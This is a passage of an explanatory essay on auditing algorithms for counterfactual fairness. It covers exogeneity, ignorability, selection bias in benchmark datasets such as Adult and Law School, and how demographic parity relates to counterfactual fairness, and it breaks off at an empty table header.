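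In this example, counterparts are no longer mutual. Someone in group 0 with a score of 50 has a U of −10 and would have scored 58 in group 1. Someone in group 1 with a score of 58 has a U of 10 and would have scored 70 in group 0, not 50. De Lara and colleagues prove that under exogeneity, if one profile is another's counterpart with some probability, the relation also holds in reverse.

Independence of each X(a') from A separately is a weaker condition than independence of the whole set (X(0), X(1)) from A. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, notes that most methods of causal inference need only the separate version, although ignorability was originally stated as the joint one. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, draw the same distinction for binary variables, calling equality of the observed and interventional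 distributions "exogeneity" and the joint independence "strong exogeneity". They say that the weaker version is testable, so an auditor who reads that exogeneity is testable should check which definition the writer is using.

"Ignorability" can mislead too, because statisticians often state it for an outcome, conditional on other variables. De Lara gives an example in which gender affects both a candidate's work experience and an employer's evaluation:

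X = αA + U_X

Y = X + βA + U_Y

Here X is experience and Y is the evaluation. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises experience by α and the evaluation by α + β. An analyst who assumes that potential evaluations are independent of gender among people with equal experience will compare men and women with the same X and find an effect of only β. The two figures differ because experience changes with gender in the first, as the number of papers does in the comparison between Clara and Vincent, but is held fixed in the second, as in the comparison with Mike. Group data can replace counterfactual data when ignorability holds for the features themselves, with nothing held fixed.

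### Two groups and more than two

With two groups, a and a', the whole population consists of people who are already in group a' and people who would have to move there. The interventional distribution is therefore a weighted average:

P(X(a')) = P(A = a') · P(X | A = a') + P(A = a) · P(X(a') | A = a).

The first distribution on the right is the observed one, and the second is the counterfactual one. As long as both groups have members, the average lies strictly between the two distributions unless they are equal, in which case it equals both. So the interventional distribution equals the observed one exactly when the counterfactual one does.

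This also means that an experiment combined with ordinary records can reveal a counterfactual distribution. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) proves a result of this kind for two treatments. In the clinic that Park and Lee describe, a fifth of patients got treatment 0 and none of them recovered, while 40% of all patients would have recovered on it. If c is the recovery rate that the other four fifths would have had on treatment 0, then 0.4 = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8c, so c = 0.5. This is the same counterfactual rate as before, calculated without using patients' ages.

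The proof requires that there be only two groups, because with three or more, differences between the observed and counterfactual rates can cancel. Suppose groups 0, 1 and 2 are the same size and half of group 2 passes a test. If everyone were in group 2, 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 would pass. The interventional rate is the average of 40%, 60% and 50%, which equals group 2's observed rate of 50%. But that observed rate is 10 percentage points higher than group 0's counterfactual rate and 10 points lower than group 1's. Audits usually divide an attribute such as race into more than two categories, so the auditor needs the counterfactual distribution to match the observed one for each pair of groups, not just a match between the observed and interventional distributions.

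### When neighbourhood affects both group and features

Suppose the university considers whether applicants took an advanced mathematics course, with X = 1 if they did. Applicants come from two neighbourhoods, Z = 0 and Z = 1, with equal chance, and the schools in neighbourhood 1 are better. Neighbourhood also predicts group membership. The probability that A = 1 is 0.2 in neighbourhood 0 and 0.8 in neighbourhood 1. The chance of having taken the course is

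P(X = 1 | A, Z) = 0.3 + 0.1A + 0.4Z.

Being in group 1 therefore adds 10 percentage points, and living in neighbourhood 1 adds 40. In this model, intervening on A does not change where people live.

If A is 1, the chance of having taken the course is 0.4 in neighbourhood 0 and 0.8 in neighbourhood 1, so the rate in any set of people depends on the share who come from neighbourhood 1. Because the neighbourhoods are equally common, the groups are too, and 80% of group 1 comes from neighbourhood 1, compared with 20% of group 0.

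| Distribution for A = 1 | People it describes | Share from neighbourhood 1 | Rate of X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Members of group 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| Interventional | Everyone | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Counterfactual | Members of group 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 |

As the formula for two groups requires, the interventional rate is the average of the other two.

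The proof fails at the step that drops the condition on group membership. If the file doesn't record neighbourhood, Z is part of the noise U, and U has a different distribution in each group. Replacing P(F(1, U) | A = 0) with P(F(1, U)) then changes the share of people from neighbourhood 1 from 20% to 50%.

An auditor who relied on the group data would greatly exaggerate the effect of group membership. The actual rate in group 0 is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Using group 1's rate of 0.72 as the counterfactual, the auditor would conclude that group membership lowers group 0's rate by 34 percentage points. It actually lowers the rate by 10 points, from 0.48 to 0.38, and the other 24 points come from where people live. If the university admitted everyone who took the course and nobody else, the auditor would make the same mistake about admissions.

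Recording neighbourhood allows a correction only if the auditor knows that neighbourhood affects group membership, not the reverse. Suppose instead that landlords turn members of group 0 away from neighbourhood 1, so that group membership affects where people live. If 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 end up in neighbourhood 1, and the equation for the course stays the same, every combination of group, neighbourhood and course is exactly as common as before. But A is now exogenous, so if members of group 0 had been in group 1, they would have lived where group 1 lives, and 72% would have taken the course. The same data are compatible with a counterfactual rate of 0.48 or 0.72, depending on whether the landlords' behaviour counts as part of the effect of group membership.

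### Why researchers expect exogeneity to hold

De Lara and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable in typical fairness problems. The attribute under audit is usually sex, race or age, and it's hard to name anything in an applicant's file that causes one of these. They also point out that ancestral closure is common in research on causal fairness and that many methods require it, including that of Kusner and colleagues.

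In an earlier version of their paper, De Lara and colleagues state that these attributes have no observable causes. In the published version, they say only that this is "presumably" so, and add that nobody can test exogeneity, so the assumption rests on plausibility. In both versions, they still conclude that the condition is "almost systematically verified" in fairness problems, which must mean that it is almost always satisfied, since they say nobody can test it.

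The absence of observable causes is a good reason to accept that no feature causes A, but a much weaker reason to accept the independence condition, because the data may omit a shared cause. For example, a test score doesn't cause an applicant's race, but the family history behind the applicant's race may also have affected their schooling. The precedent is an even weaker reason, because it shows only that researchers need the assumption for their methods to work, not that the assumption is true.

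Whether observed group data equal the counterfactual data also depends on the attribute. Fawkes and colleagues are willing to treat sex at birth as roughly random in a whole population, but not race. Some causal models of fairness also allow for a shared cause. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) includes a model of a reoffending risk score in which birthplace influences both race and the score.

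Records of groups and features alone can't show whether the observed data equal the counterfactual data, because some exogenous model always fits them. A proof by Fawkes and colleagues constructs such a model. Each person has a set of features for every group they might be in, drawn independently of their actual group, and their actual group determines which set is recorded. For the mathematics course, each applicant would have a 38% chance of taking it in group 0 and a 72% chance in group 1. This model reproduces the records of group and course exactly, whatever role neighbourhood played.

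Tian and Pearl's test would compare the records with the results of an experiment that assigns the attribute. Researchers can assign a drug or the name on a résumé, but they cannot assign people's sex or race at birth. An auditor who relies on exogeneity therefore has to justify it using knowledge of how people came to be in their groups.

### Equal distributions and individual people

Even if exogeneity holds, De Lara and colleagues stress that it doesn't identify anyone's counterpart. The university's group data show that members of group 0 would have scored 58, 68 and 78 in equal shares, but not that the rejected applicant with a score of 60 would have scored 68. There are six ways to match the three scores in group 0 one-to-one with the three in group 1. In four, the applicant would have passed the cutoff of 65, and in the other two they would have scored 58 and failed.

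Given the plain cutoff's group admission rates of one third and two thirds, Tian and Pearl's bounds imply that between a third and two thirds of applicants would get in as members of group 1 but not as members of group 0. The share is one third under the original equation and two thirds if the noise changes sign in group 1. An auditor with only the group data can therefore tell that the rule treats at least a third of applicants unfairly, but not which ones.

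Two groups can have identical data even when changing a person's group would change their decision. De Lara and colleagues construct a model in which a feature equals U in group 1 and 1 − U in group 0. Suppose U is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and is independent of A. The feature then has the same distribution in both groups, and a rule that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts half of each group without using A. But a person with a feature of 0.9 in one group would have had 0.1 in the other. Everyone except those exactly at the cutoff would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

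Even a perfect experiment would leave this gap, as in the earlier example where the noise changed sign. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial of a drug in which health at dose t is normally distributed with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. A patient named Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5, below the average of about 7.8 for that dose. At a dose of 6, the average is about 9.7. If patients keep their rank when the dose changes, Alice would have scored about 6.9 at that dose. If the ranks reverse, so that the patients who do worst at one dose do best at the other, she would have scored about 12.6. Both models predict the same results for every group in every trial.

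De Lara concludes that the analyst can only choose between such models. He cites the statistician Philip Dawid, who in 2000 called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and recommended that causal analysis stop at the effects of interventions. De Lara replies that people need counterfactuals to express ideas such as harm and individual fairness, and that fairness to individuals is the only kind with a basis in French law. He proposes stating the choice of model openly and keeping it separate from what data can test.

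This reply justifies asking about individuals, but it doesn't establish which answer is correct. For the university's single test, the auditor can at least dismiss reversed ranks as implausible. With several features, "the same rank" has no single meaning. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) describes several ways to extend the idea of rank, including one that takes the features in a chosen order and another that defines ranks for all of them jointly.

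## Checking for shared causes and selective samples

To defend exogeneity, an auditor has to check that the attribute and the features share no causes in the general population, and that the way people were selected into the data didn't create group differences that the attribute didn't cause. Sex at birth does well on the first check but often fails the second.

### Shared causes in the general population

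Sex at birth is close to random. Parents' income and schooling affect much of a child's later life but hardly affect whether the child is a girl or a boy. Fawkes and colleagues accept ignorability for sex in the population of a whole country, but concede that it holds only approximately.

Some evidence suggests that birth sex isn't perfectly random. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds* describes a study of more than 146,000 pregnancies among 58,000 US nurses that linked birth sex to the mother's age, certain genes and the sexes of older siblings. Family planning could explain some of the sibling pattern. Parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third, so all-girl and all-boy families would be unusually common among larger families even if each child's sex were random.

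The mother's age could matter to an auditor because it may also affect how the child grows up. But a slight departure from randomness changes the observed gap very little. In the earlier example with two neighbourhoods, the probability of being in group 1 was 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other, which added 24 percentage points to the gap in who took advanced mathematics. Probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 would add only 0.8 points.

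Plečko and Bareinboim give China's one-child policy as an example of a larger departure. The policy mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards boys, so sex became correlated with living in a city, which can also affect schooling and work.

Ignorability is much harder to defend for race. A child's race is correlated with family income, schooling and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything later recorded about the child, so Fawkes and colleagues don't accept ignorability for race in any population. Treating the parents' race as sensitive too doesn't solve the problem, because it is correlated with the same circumstances one generation earlier. Plečko and Bareinboim give the example of redlining, in which lenders reject applications based on postcode and so turn away mostly minority applicants. An auditor could count family circumstances as part of race, but that would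 only define what changing someone's race means without showing that race is exogenous.

Age can be linked to family background, even though nothing in a person's file causes their date of birth. If one ethnic group has had more births or more immigration in recent decades, its members will be younger on average. Poorer people also tend to die earlier, so even a complete census of a country's 80-year-olds is a selective sample of the people born in their year, with better-off people overrepresented.

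For disability, the answer depends on the condition. Fawkes and colleagues think that many disabilities can't be said to have a cause. That is plausible for some conditions present from birth, but not for a back injury from years of warehouse work, because the person's job history, which is one of the features, caused the injury. An auditor who puts all disabilities in one category therefore can't give a single answer.

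### How people enter the data

Let R = 1 for people in the wider population who appear in the audited data. Even if sex is random at birth, it may affect who has R = 1, and the auditor sees only those people.

In the law-school data, ignorability requires matching marks and also implies that all the men who applied would still have gone to college and taken the entrance exam if they had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues test this claim by considering the 1950s, when many women had little access to higher education. Most of the men at college then would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades to compare.

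A small example shows how this misleads an auditor. Suppose sex has no effect on test scores, and half of women and half of men score high. Half of men apply to the university, whatever their score. Half of women with high scores also apply, but only a tenth of women with low scores do, perhaps because teachers encourage only the strongest girls. Out of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the applicants are as follows.

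| Sex | High scorers who apply | Low scorers who apply | Share of applicants with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 83% |
| Men | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% |

If the male applicants had been women, their scores would have been the same, so 50% would still have had high scores. Among the women who actually applied, 83% have high scores. An auditor who used these women as the men's counterfactuals would conclude that being a woman raises the share of high scorers by 33 percentage points, when it has no effect on anyone's score. If the university admits only high scorers, sex doesn't affect whether any applicant is admitted, but this comparison would make the rule look biased against men.

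### The exact condition

Fawkes and colleagues assume that sex is exogenous in the whole population and ask when an exogenous model fitted to the selected people can still have the right counterfactuals. Their Proposition 2 states that such a model exists exactly when ignorability holds among the people in the data. For all groups a and a', this means

P(X(a) | A = a, R = 1) = P(X(a) | A = a', R = 1).

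In the example, with women as group a, the share of high scorers is 83% on the left and 50% on the right.

Ignorability is necessary because every exogenous model implies it for the people the model describes. To show that it is also sufficient, Fawkes and colleagues use their construction in which each person has a set of features for every group. Strictly, this requires the whole collection of feature sets to be independent of A. If each X(a) is only separately independent of A, an exogenous model can reproduce the group distributions but may get individual counterparts wrong.

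When the condition fails, the noise in any correct model depends on the sensitive attribute in a way the auditor can't determine from the data. The auditor then needs more data or more assumptions to recover even the group's counterfactual distribution.

Proposition 3 restates the condition in terms of who gets into the data. Write R(a') for whether a person would have appeared in the data if they had been in group a'. Ignorability holds among the selected people exactly when, for all groups a and a' and all features x that occur in group a,

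P(R(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a) = P(R(a') = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a').

The proof applies Bayes' rule to both sides of the condition in Proposition 2. Each side becomes the chance of entering the data given X(a) = x, times the population probability that X(a) = x, divided by the group's overall rate of entry. Because ignorability holds in the whole population, the probability that X(a) = x is the same in both groups and cancels. Ignorability also makes members of group a' whose features would have been x in group a comparable to actual members of group a with features x, so the auditor can describe both sides using the same people.

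Fawkes and colleagues call the resulting condition a scaled version of counterfactual fairness. It applies to entry into the data instead of a model's decision, and it compares chances after dividing them by each group's overall rate. In the example, 30% of women and 50% of men apply. A woman with a low score has a relative chance of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33, but as a man she would have had 0.5/0.5 = 1. A woman with a high score has a relative chance of 0.5/0.3 = 1.67, compared with 1 as a man. The condition fails for her even though her actual chance of applying is 0.5 in either case, because the low-scoring women, few of whom applied, bring down the overall rate for women.

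If women applied at a rate of 0.3 whatever their score, every relative chance would be 1 and ignorability would hold, even though women would make up only 37.5% of applicants. The comparison is therefore undermined when sex changes which kinds of people apply, not merely when the sex ratio is uneven.

Past decisions can have the same effect. In the university example, where X = 60 + 8A + U, an auditor might have records only of admitted students. Under the plain cutoff of 65, the admitted students from group 0 all scored 70, while those from group 1 scored 68 or 78 in equal shares. The group 0 students all have U = 10, so they would have scored 78 had they been in group 1. The observed group 1 average of 73 understates this.

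The cutoff on X − 8A is counterfactually fair. Under it, admitted students in both groups have U = 10. Those from group 0 scored 70 and those from group 1 scored 78, so the group data again match the counterfactual. An auditor with records only of admitted students can therefore rely on this comparison if the university chose them fairly, up to a constant factor for each group, but the auditor is often trying to find out whether it did.

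An auditor could narrow the question to people who would have entered the data in either group. In the example with men and women, suppose that among people with the same score, applying as a man is independent of applying as a woman. Then 83% of the male applicants who would also have applied as women have high scores, the same share as among the female applicants. But nobody can identify these men from the data or test the independence assumption. Fawkes and colleagues compare this to a medical trial in which some patients die before it ends, so researchers can't tell who would have survived both with and without the treatment.

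### Three ways to defend a sample

Fawkes and colleagues ask anyone who relies on an exogenous model to justify one of three claims:

1. The data cover the whole population, as in a census.
2. There was selection, but it didn't create a link between the attribute and people's potential features. A random sample meets this condition.
3. Both the attribute and the features helped determine who entered the data, but their influences balance in exactly the way that Proposition 3 requires.

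To claim that selection was harmless, the auditor has to show either that the features didn't affect who entered the data or that the attribute affected neither the features nor entry. Showing that the selection rule ignored sex isn't enough, because the plain cutoff ignores group membership but still selects on a score that group membership affects.

The claim about exact balance conflicts with faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference. Faithfulness means that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph implies it, and never because separate effects happen to cancel out. The cutoff on X − 8A violates faithfulness because being in group 1 adds 8 points to a person's score and also raises the score they need by 8 points, so it has no net effect on admission. If U could take any value in a range, an adjustment of 7 or 9 points would leave a net effect.

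The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation is very unlikely. For some families of distributions, it provably has probability zero if effect sizes are drawn from a continuous distribution. But institutions sometimes cancel effects on purpose, and Fawkes and colleagues note that critics cite policy decisions as an example. A university that deliberately corrected for unequal coaching might come close to exact cancellation. The auditor would need evidence of that policy, and the law-school data contain none. Those data also don't cover the whole population, and people with better grades and exam scores are more likely to apply, so none of the three claims is credible for this dataset.

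In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed the datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods, leaving out those with no real decision to model. They report selection bias in 85% of the remaining datasets, although their itemised list shows it in 11 of 12. For example, banks know whether a loan was repaid only if they granted it, and a telephone marketing campaign has data only on customers who answered. The exception is a hospital dataset sampled from the same pool of patients the model would be used on.

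That exception depends on which population the auditor cares about. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues call this the reference population, and argue that it should include at least everyone the model will assess. Sometimes it should be broader. If women know that a firm doesn't hire women, few will apply, and the firm may look fair when an auditor compares its hires only with its applicants. The hospital's patients are also a selected sample of the wider population, since people differ in how readily they seek care.

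*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reports that the widely used version of the Berkeley data covers only the six largest of 85 departments, which adds another layer of selection. The paper concludes that these data can't show whether admissions were fair if hidden shared causes are possible, and that allowing for selection as well would not change this conclusion.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether selection has distorted the comparison between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes conditions under which the best possible model for a selected sample is also the best for every group in the full population, even though selection depends on both features and group. In the example with men and women, a model could correctly predict later grades from test scores for everyone, including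 people who didn't apply, but the female applicants would still be a poor guide to what the male applicants would have been like as women.

### A test that can rule ignorability out

Proposition 3 also gives the auditor a test. By the proposition, women with features x enter the data at a rate equal to their chance of entering as men, multiplied by the ratio of women's overall rate of entry to men's. Since no chance can exceed 1, no type of woman can enter at a rate above that ratio. Corollary 5 states this for any two groups: ignorability fails if, for some features x that occur in group a,

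P(R = 1 | X = x, A = a) > P(R = 1 | A = a) / P(R = 1 | A = a').

The auditor can calculate the threshold on the right from the groups' ratio in the data divided by their ratio in the population. The chance on the left is harder to find because the data contain only people who were included. To find it, the auditor usually needs either outside information about who was left out or a known rule for inclusion.

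Fawkes and colleagues calculated the threshold for women in three popular datasets, using population figures from the World Bank.

| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes) | 33% | 51% | 0.475 |
| Law School | 44% | 50% | 0.753 |
| German Credit | 31% | 52% | 0.421 |

The Adult dataset fails the test. It contains 48,842 people from US Census Bureau data, and its creators kept only people who met fixed criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100 a year. Any woman in the source data who met the criteria had a 100% chance of being included, well above 47.5%. Under ignorability, she would have been about twice as likely to be included if she had been a man, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that if sex is exogenous in the population, no exogenous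 model of this dataset has the right counterfactuals.

Fawkes and colleagues describe the source of Adult as a census, but Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it in *Retiring Adult* to the 1994 Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month. The chance that a particular working woman in the United States appears in Adult is therefore tiny, not 1. The result still holds if the people surveyed are treated as the population and are roughly representative in sex and other characteristics. Every woman surveyed who met the criteria was included, and random sampling beforehand would not have changed how the groups compare.

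This failure affects a lot of research. Ding and colleagues found that more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used the Adult dataset. Fawkes and colleagues name two, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019), that tried to separate fair from unfair routes of influence. The methods in both papers rely on independent noise, so their results on Adult lack the usual guarantee.

Fawkes and colleagues don't show a violation in the other two datasets, and the thresholds for both are doubtful. For Law School, their table gives 0.753, but the percentages in their appendix give 0.789. To show a violation at either value, an auditor would have to find a combination of grades and exam scores for which more than three quarters of women entered the data.

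German Credit has a more serious problem. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, explains that sex can't be recovered from the records, because single men share a code with women who are not single. The 31% figure for women therefore has no sound basis. The records also date from 1973 to 1975, not 1994 as Fawkes and colleagues assumed, and whoever compiled them deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had.

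Data can pass this test even when ignorability fails. In the example with men and women, the threshold is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The highest rate of entry among women is 0.5, for those with high scores, which is below the threshold, so the data pass. Yet the observed share of high scorers is 83%, while the counterfactual share is 50%. Fawkes and colleagues warn that a pass is not good evidence for an exogenous model, and that the auditor still has to defend one of the three claims about the sample.

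A dataset with the same proportions of men and women as the population cannot fail the test, because the threshold is then 1 and no probability can exceed it. A small sample from a large population will almost always pass, because each person had little chance of being included. The test works best for data like Adult, where a fixed rule included everyone of a certain type and one group is under-represented.

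### Links that the attribute could not have caused

A simpler check uses features that the attribute can't affect. A person's race and year of birth would be the same if their sex were different, so ignorability requires these features to have the same distribution among the men and women in the data. The auditor can't refute ignorability from the records alone, but knowing that sex doesn't affect race or year of birth makes it testable.

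Plečko and Bareinboim found that sex was associated with both age and race in the Adult dataset. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with reoffending risk scores, they found that race was associated with both age and sex (p < 0.001 for all four associations). They take these associations as signs of shared causes that the data don't record.

Selection is at least as good an explanation for Adult, which includes only people with paid work. Whether people work for pay can vary with age and race differently for women than for men. Either explanation is enough to violate ignorability for the full set of features, so the auditor can reject it without deciding between them.

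Geneticists have used the same idea to look for selection in UK Biobank, a large health database of British volunteers. Genes outside the sex chromosomes should be about equally common in men and women. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* describes the resulting dispute. Pirastu and colleagues argued that differences in gene frequency between the sexes may reflect which men and women volunteered. Benonisdottir and Kong later found no evidence that genes affected participation differently by sex. Kasimatis and colleagues traced many of the apparent differences to a measurement error: probes for other chromosomes had attached to the sex chromosomes.

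An auditor who finds such an association should therefore check for recording errors before attributing it to selection. Finding no association doesn't establish ignorability either, because men and women in the data could match in age and race but differ in ambition or talent.

An effect can sometimes be estimated even from a selected sample. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering a treatment's average effect on the whole population from such a sample. Those conditions depend on assumptions about how people came to receive the treatment and to enter the sample, so the auditor still has to know something about both. Even with the average effect, the auditor wouldn't know what the applicants in one group would have been like in another.

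### Whether counterfactual fairness requires ancestral closure

Plečko and Bareinboim criticize counterfactual fairness for requiring ancestral closure, which means that an analyst must measure every ancestor of a sensitive attribute in the causal model and treat it as sensitive. They consider this unrealistic. They also argue that closure rules out spurious effects by construction. These effects are the part of a group difference that comes from causes shared by the attribute and the outcome. Fawkes and colleagues also describe closure as an explicit requirement, but they use the term more broadly to exclude hidden shared causes as well.

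Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, denies that closure was ever a requirement. The original paper, which Silva co-wrote with Kusner and colleagues, states that a fair predictor may use a cause of a sensitive attribute even if that cause is not itself sensitive. It adds that anyone who finds this counterintuitive should reconsider their list of sensitive attributes, and that the list should "typically" be closed. Silva says this paragraph came out of a discussion with reviewers and accepts responsibility for its confusing wording. Which attributes to protect is a value judgement that the analyst makes before applying the definition.

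Later researchers did build on the stronger reading. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) cites the paragraph on closure and assumes that nothing in the causal graph causes the sensitive attribute. With that assumption, an analyst with an incomplete graph can determine which features the attribute affects. The paper describes the assumption as often true of real datasets, since education and salary, for example, can't cause sex. That is a good reason to rule out features as causes of sex, but it doesn't address how people entered the data.

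Silva is right about the definition, which gives a clear answer even when the attribute and the features share a cause. In the two-region version of the university example, the plain cutoff was counterfactually fair even though region, which determined group membership, was not listed as a sensitive attribute.

Even with this reply, the auditor can't use group 1's scores as a substitute, because they are 8 points higher than the scores members of group 0 would have had if they had been in group 1. If the auditor adds region to the sensitive attributes, group 1's scores become a valid substitute again, because changing both attributes adds the 8 points. But the auditor is then asking what would have happened if the applicant had been a northerner in group 1, instead of what would have happened if only the applicant's group had changed. The definition doesn't require closure, but without it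 the auditor may be unable to use group data in place of interventions. Adding causes to the list also works only if the auditor knows what they are, so Plečko and Bareinboim's practical objection still applies.

Fawkes and colleagues observe that most published causal graphs assume ignorability. Silva also dismisses this as irrelevant, arguing that the papers were introducing new concepts and kept their examples simple. This is a fair defence of those papers, but an auditor who copies one of their graphs still has to justify the assumption for the data being audited.

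### The applicant with a disability

Fawkes and colleagues give an example in which the attribute is a severe disability that halves the time a person can work or study. Someone with this disability who finishes college, takes the entrance exam and does well enough to apply to law school would probably have done exceptionally well without it. But an exogenous model fitted to the applicants gives this person the features of an average applicant without the disability. A predictor that is fair according to the model would therefore treat them as average, which seems unfair.

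Silva replies that counterfactual fairness can recognise this applicant's ability. Suppose X(0) is a person's score with the disability, X(1) is their score without it, and the predictor is a weighted sum of the two with positive weights. This predictor is counterfactually fair because neither X(0) nor X(1) depends on whether the person actually has the disability. Silva also assumes monotonicity, which here means that nobody would score lower without the disability.

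Suppose the disability lowers every score by 8 points, and two applicants both score 70. The applicant with the disability would have scored 78 without it, and the other would have scored 62 with it. With equal weights, the predictor gives the first applicant (70 + 78)/2 = 74 and the second (62 + 70)/2 = 66, so the applicant who overcame more gets the higher rating.

This answers any claim that the definition itself makes exceptional applicants look average, but not the objection to fitting an exogenous model, because the calculation uses the correct score of 78. To see the difference, suppose scores without the disability are 58, 68 and 78 in equal shares, scores with it are 50, 60 and 70, and only people who score at least 65 apply. The applicants with the disability all score 70, and those without it score 68 or 78 in equal shares.

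An exogenous model of these applicants has to give those with the disability a counterfactual score of 68 or 78 with equal probability, for an average of 73. Silva's predictor then rates them at (70 + 73)/2 = 71.5 on average, instead of 74. Under the same model, applicants without the disability who score 68 and 78 get ratings of 69 and 74, which also average 71.5, so the exceptional applicants are treated as average, as Fawkes and colleagues warned.

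The exogenous model also contradicts Silva's monotonicity assumption here, because it implies that some people would have dropped from 70 to 68 without the disability. An auditor who is confident in monotonicity would have to give up exogeneity for these data. Silva would probably not object, since he agrees that selection bias is extremely important. He thinks Fawkes and colleagues could have gone further and discussed how changes in selection also make predictions less accurate over time.

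Silva thinks a different criticism of counterfactual fairness has a stronger basis. The applicant will still have the disability at law school, so if a predictor gives weight to the score they would have had without it, the school may admit someone who then struggles to graduate. He answers that institutions should bear more of the burden of failure, for example by making it easy for students to transfer to a programme that suits them better.

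## What a test of equal group outcomes shows about counterfactual fairness

The easiest check for an auditor is to compare the predictions each group receives. If the sensitive attribute is exogenous, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, so unequal predictions prove that the predictor is unfair to some people. Equal predictions don't prove that it is counterfactually fair, because a rule can accept the same share of every group and still give half of all applicants the opposite of the decision they would have received in another group.

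### Why a fair predictor gives groups equal outcomes

Fawkes and colleagues prove the implication for any predictor that uses the features, the attribute and possibly some independent randomness. Let a and a' be two groups, and let y be any prediction.

1. P(Ŷ = y | A = a') = P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a'), because setting people to the group they are already in changes nothing.
2. This equals P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a). Under exogeneity, both groups would have the same distribution of features in group a', and so the same distribution of predictions.
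3. This equals the average of P(Ŷ(a') = y | X = x, A = a) over the features x of people in group a.
4. This equals the average of P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) over the same people, by the definition of counterfactual fairness.
5. This equals P(Ŷ(a) = y | A = a), which is P(Ŷ = y | A = a), again because these people are already in group a.

The first and last expressions are the two sides of the demographic parity equation. The university's plain cutoff admits a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1, so under exogeneity it can't be counterfactually fair.

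Under exogeneity, any impact ratio other than 1 refutes counterfactual fairness, provided the gap is too large to be due to chance. A ratio of 0.9 can therefore refute counterfactual fairness, even though it is not evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule.

Only step 2 uses exogeneity. Without it, a counterfactually fair predictor can have a gap of

P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a') − P(Ŷ(a') = y | A = a),

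which is the difference that would remain between the two sets of people if all of them were in group a'. In the version of the university example with two regions, northerners would score 8 points more in either group. The plain cutoff therefore admits twice as large a share of group 1, although no applicant's decision depends on their group. Selection can have the same effect, as in the earlier example where low-scoring women rarely applied. A failed parity test therefore refutes the combination of counterfactual fairness and exogeneity. An auditor who wants to blame the predictor needs separate grounds for believing in exogeneity.

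Fawkes and colleagues also argue for a converse. If the attribute is exogenous in the whole population but ignorability fails among the people in the data, then some counterfactually fair predictor violates parity in those data. Their predictor gives each person the value that some feature would have had in a fixed group. In the university example, X − 8A is the score an applicant would have had in group 0. Among students admitted under the plain cutoff, it is 70 for everyone from group 0, but 60 for half of those from group 1 and 70 for the other half. The construction works when a person's recorded features determine the value. When they don't, Fawkes and colleagues draw the value at random, which leaves a gap in their proof. A person in the fixed group would get their own value, but the same person in another group would get a random one, which violates counterfactual fairness.

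The 2017 paper by Kusner and colleagues that introduced counterfactual fairness also linked it to parity. In Lemma 2, they assume that the noise is independent of the attribute and derive parity from two conditions. The attribute and features must determine all the noise that the predictor uses, and any recorded variables the predictor uses must be independent of the attribute given that noise. The first condition matters when software uses a best estimate of the noise. Suppose the university recorded scores for group 0 but lost those for group 1. Its best estimates of U would be −10, 0 or 10 in group 0 and 0 for everyone in group 1. The noise has the same distribution in both groups, but the estimates don't, so a predictor based on them would fail the parity test. It would also be unfair, because an applicant with a U of 10 would get credit for it only in group 0.

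De Lara and colleagues prove the implication again in their Proposition 16 and add that the converse fails in general.

The proof by Fawkes and colleagues applies to any exogenous model an analyst fits, even if the model is wrong. If a developer makes a predictor fair according to a mistaken model, the predictor will still satisfy parity on any data that the model fits. They conclude that parity may then be all the developer has achieved.

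### How many decisions group membership could reverse

Suppose a deterministic model accepts or rejects each person, and accepts a share p0 of group 0 and a share p1 of group 1. Under exogeneity, p0 is also the share of the whole population that the model would accept if everyone were in group 0, and p1 is the share it would accept if everyone were in group 1.

Let q be the share of people whom the model would accept in either group. Then it would accept p0 − q only in group 0 and p1 − q only in group 1, so the share of people whose decision depends on their group is

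p0 + p1 − 2q.

The auditor doesn't know q but can bound it. It can't exceed the smaller of p0 and p1. If p0 and p1 add up to more than 1, the two sets of accepted people must overlap by at least p0 + p1 − 1, and otherwise they need not overlap at all. Substituting these limits gives

|p1 − p0| ≤ share reversed ≤ the smaller of p0 + p1 and 2 − p0 − p1.

| Acceptance rate in group 0 | Acceptance rate in group 1 | Smallest share reversed | Largest share reversed |
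|---|---|---|---|
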